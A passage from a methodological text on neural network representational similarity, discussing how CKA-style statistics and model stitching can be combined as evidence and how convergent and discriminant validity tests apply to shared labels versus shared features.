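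A similarity statistic doesn't have to be independent of function to add to the evidence from transfer performance. Linear CKA is not independent in this sense. Harvey and colleagues showed that it equals an average agreement between readouts, and Ding and colleagues judged it by its relation to accuracy. But a statistic that has tracked many functions across many networks can still be informative about a pair of models for which researchers have tested only one function. Similarly, a blood test validated against biopsies can give doctors new information about a patient who hasn't had a biopsy.

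Likelihood ratios show why it matters that the statistic is computed separately from the transfer result. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that transfer succeeds for 95% of pairs that share representations and 90% of pairs that don't, and that the statistic passes its threshold for 80% of pairs that share and 10% of those that don't. If the two results are unrelated once we know whether a pair shares representations, passing both multiplies the odds of sharing by 1.06 × 8, or about 8.4. If the statistic instead passes exactly when transfer succeeds, because both depend on the same fitted map, passing both multiplies the odds by only 1.06.

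Researchers can make a similarity score depend on the transfer result without noticing. They may report how well the transfer map reconstructs the inputs used to fit it, or compute CKA only at the layers with the best transfer. Using fresh inputs and choosing the layer in advance avoids both problems, but the two scores can still share a source of error. For example, well-separated classes can raise both.

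### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists faced a version of this problem with personality tests. Two questionnaires may agree because both measure anxiety, or because some people tick "yes" to everything. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske (1959) proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods. The measures have convergent validity if different methods agree about the same trait, and discriminant validity if measures of different traits don't agree too closely, even when they use the same method.

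For neural networks, one trait could be sorting inputs into the same classes (shared labels), and the other could be using the same cues to do it (shared features).

| Trait | Measured by transfer | Measured by a statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Shared labels | Accuracy of an ordinary stitched network | Neighbour overlap, compared with ordinary shuffles |
| Shared features | Agreement under invariance-aware stitching | Neighbour overlap, compared with shuffles within classes |

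A researcher would fill in all four cells for many pairs of networks and then correlate the cells. The two measures in each row should correlate well. If the two measures in a column correlate even better, the method is probably measuring something other than the trait, such as how tightly the activations cluster.

For this test to work, the pool needs pairs that share labels but not features, such as Smith and colleagues' colour and digit networks on images where every digit has its own colour. It also needs pairs that share both and pairs that share neither. If labels and features always go together in the pool, nobody can tell which of them a measure detects. Bo and colleagues' pool included untrained networks, which differ from trained ones in both respects, so their correlation of 0.70 is good evidence of convergent validity but almost no evidence of discriminant validity.

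Ordinary stitching worked between the colour and digit networks even though they use different cues, so high stitching accuracy can't establish that two networks share features. Invariance-aware stitching fell to chance at deeper layers for Athanasiadis and colleagues' pixel-trained network, as a measure of shared features should when networks use different cues. Existing results for these networks don't include the similarity statistic with shuffles within classes, which researchers could easily compute.

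### Where transfer alone is enough

When researchers claim only that one part can replace another for a stated task, transfer is the right test and a similarity statistic adds little. Such a claim asserts only compatibility, and Ciernik and colleagues describe stitching as a measure of compatibility rather than similarity. Avitan and Golan similarly accept that accurate prediction is useful in a brain–computer interface whatever the mechanism behind it.

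A company that wants to connect a new image model to its existing caption writer needs to know whether the captions are good. Even a CKA of 0.9999 wouldn't establish that, and a low CKA would be no reason to reject a combination that works. The company has to test the exact map it will use on the kinds of images its customers will send, and test it again if those images change, for example from holiday photographs to X-rays.
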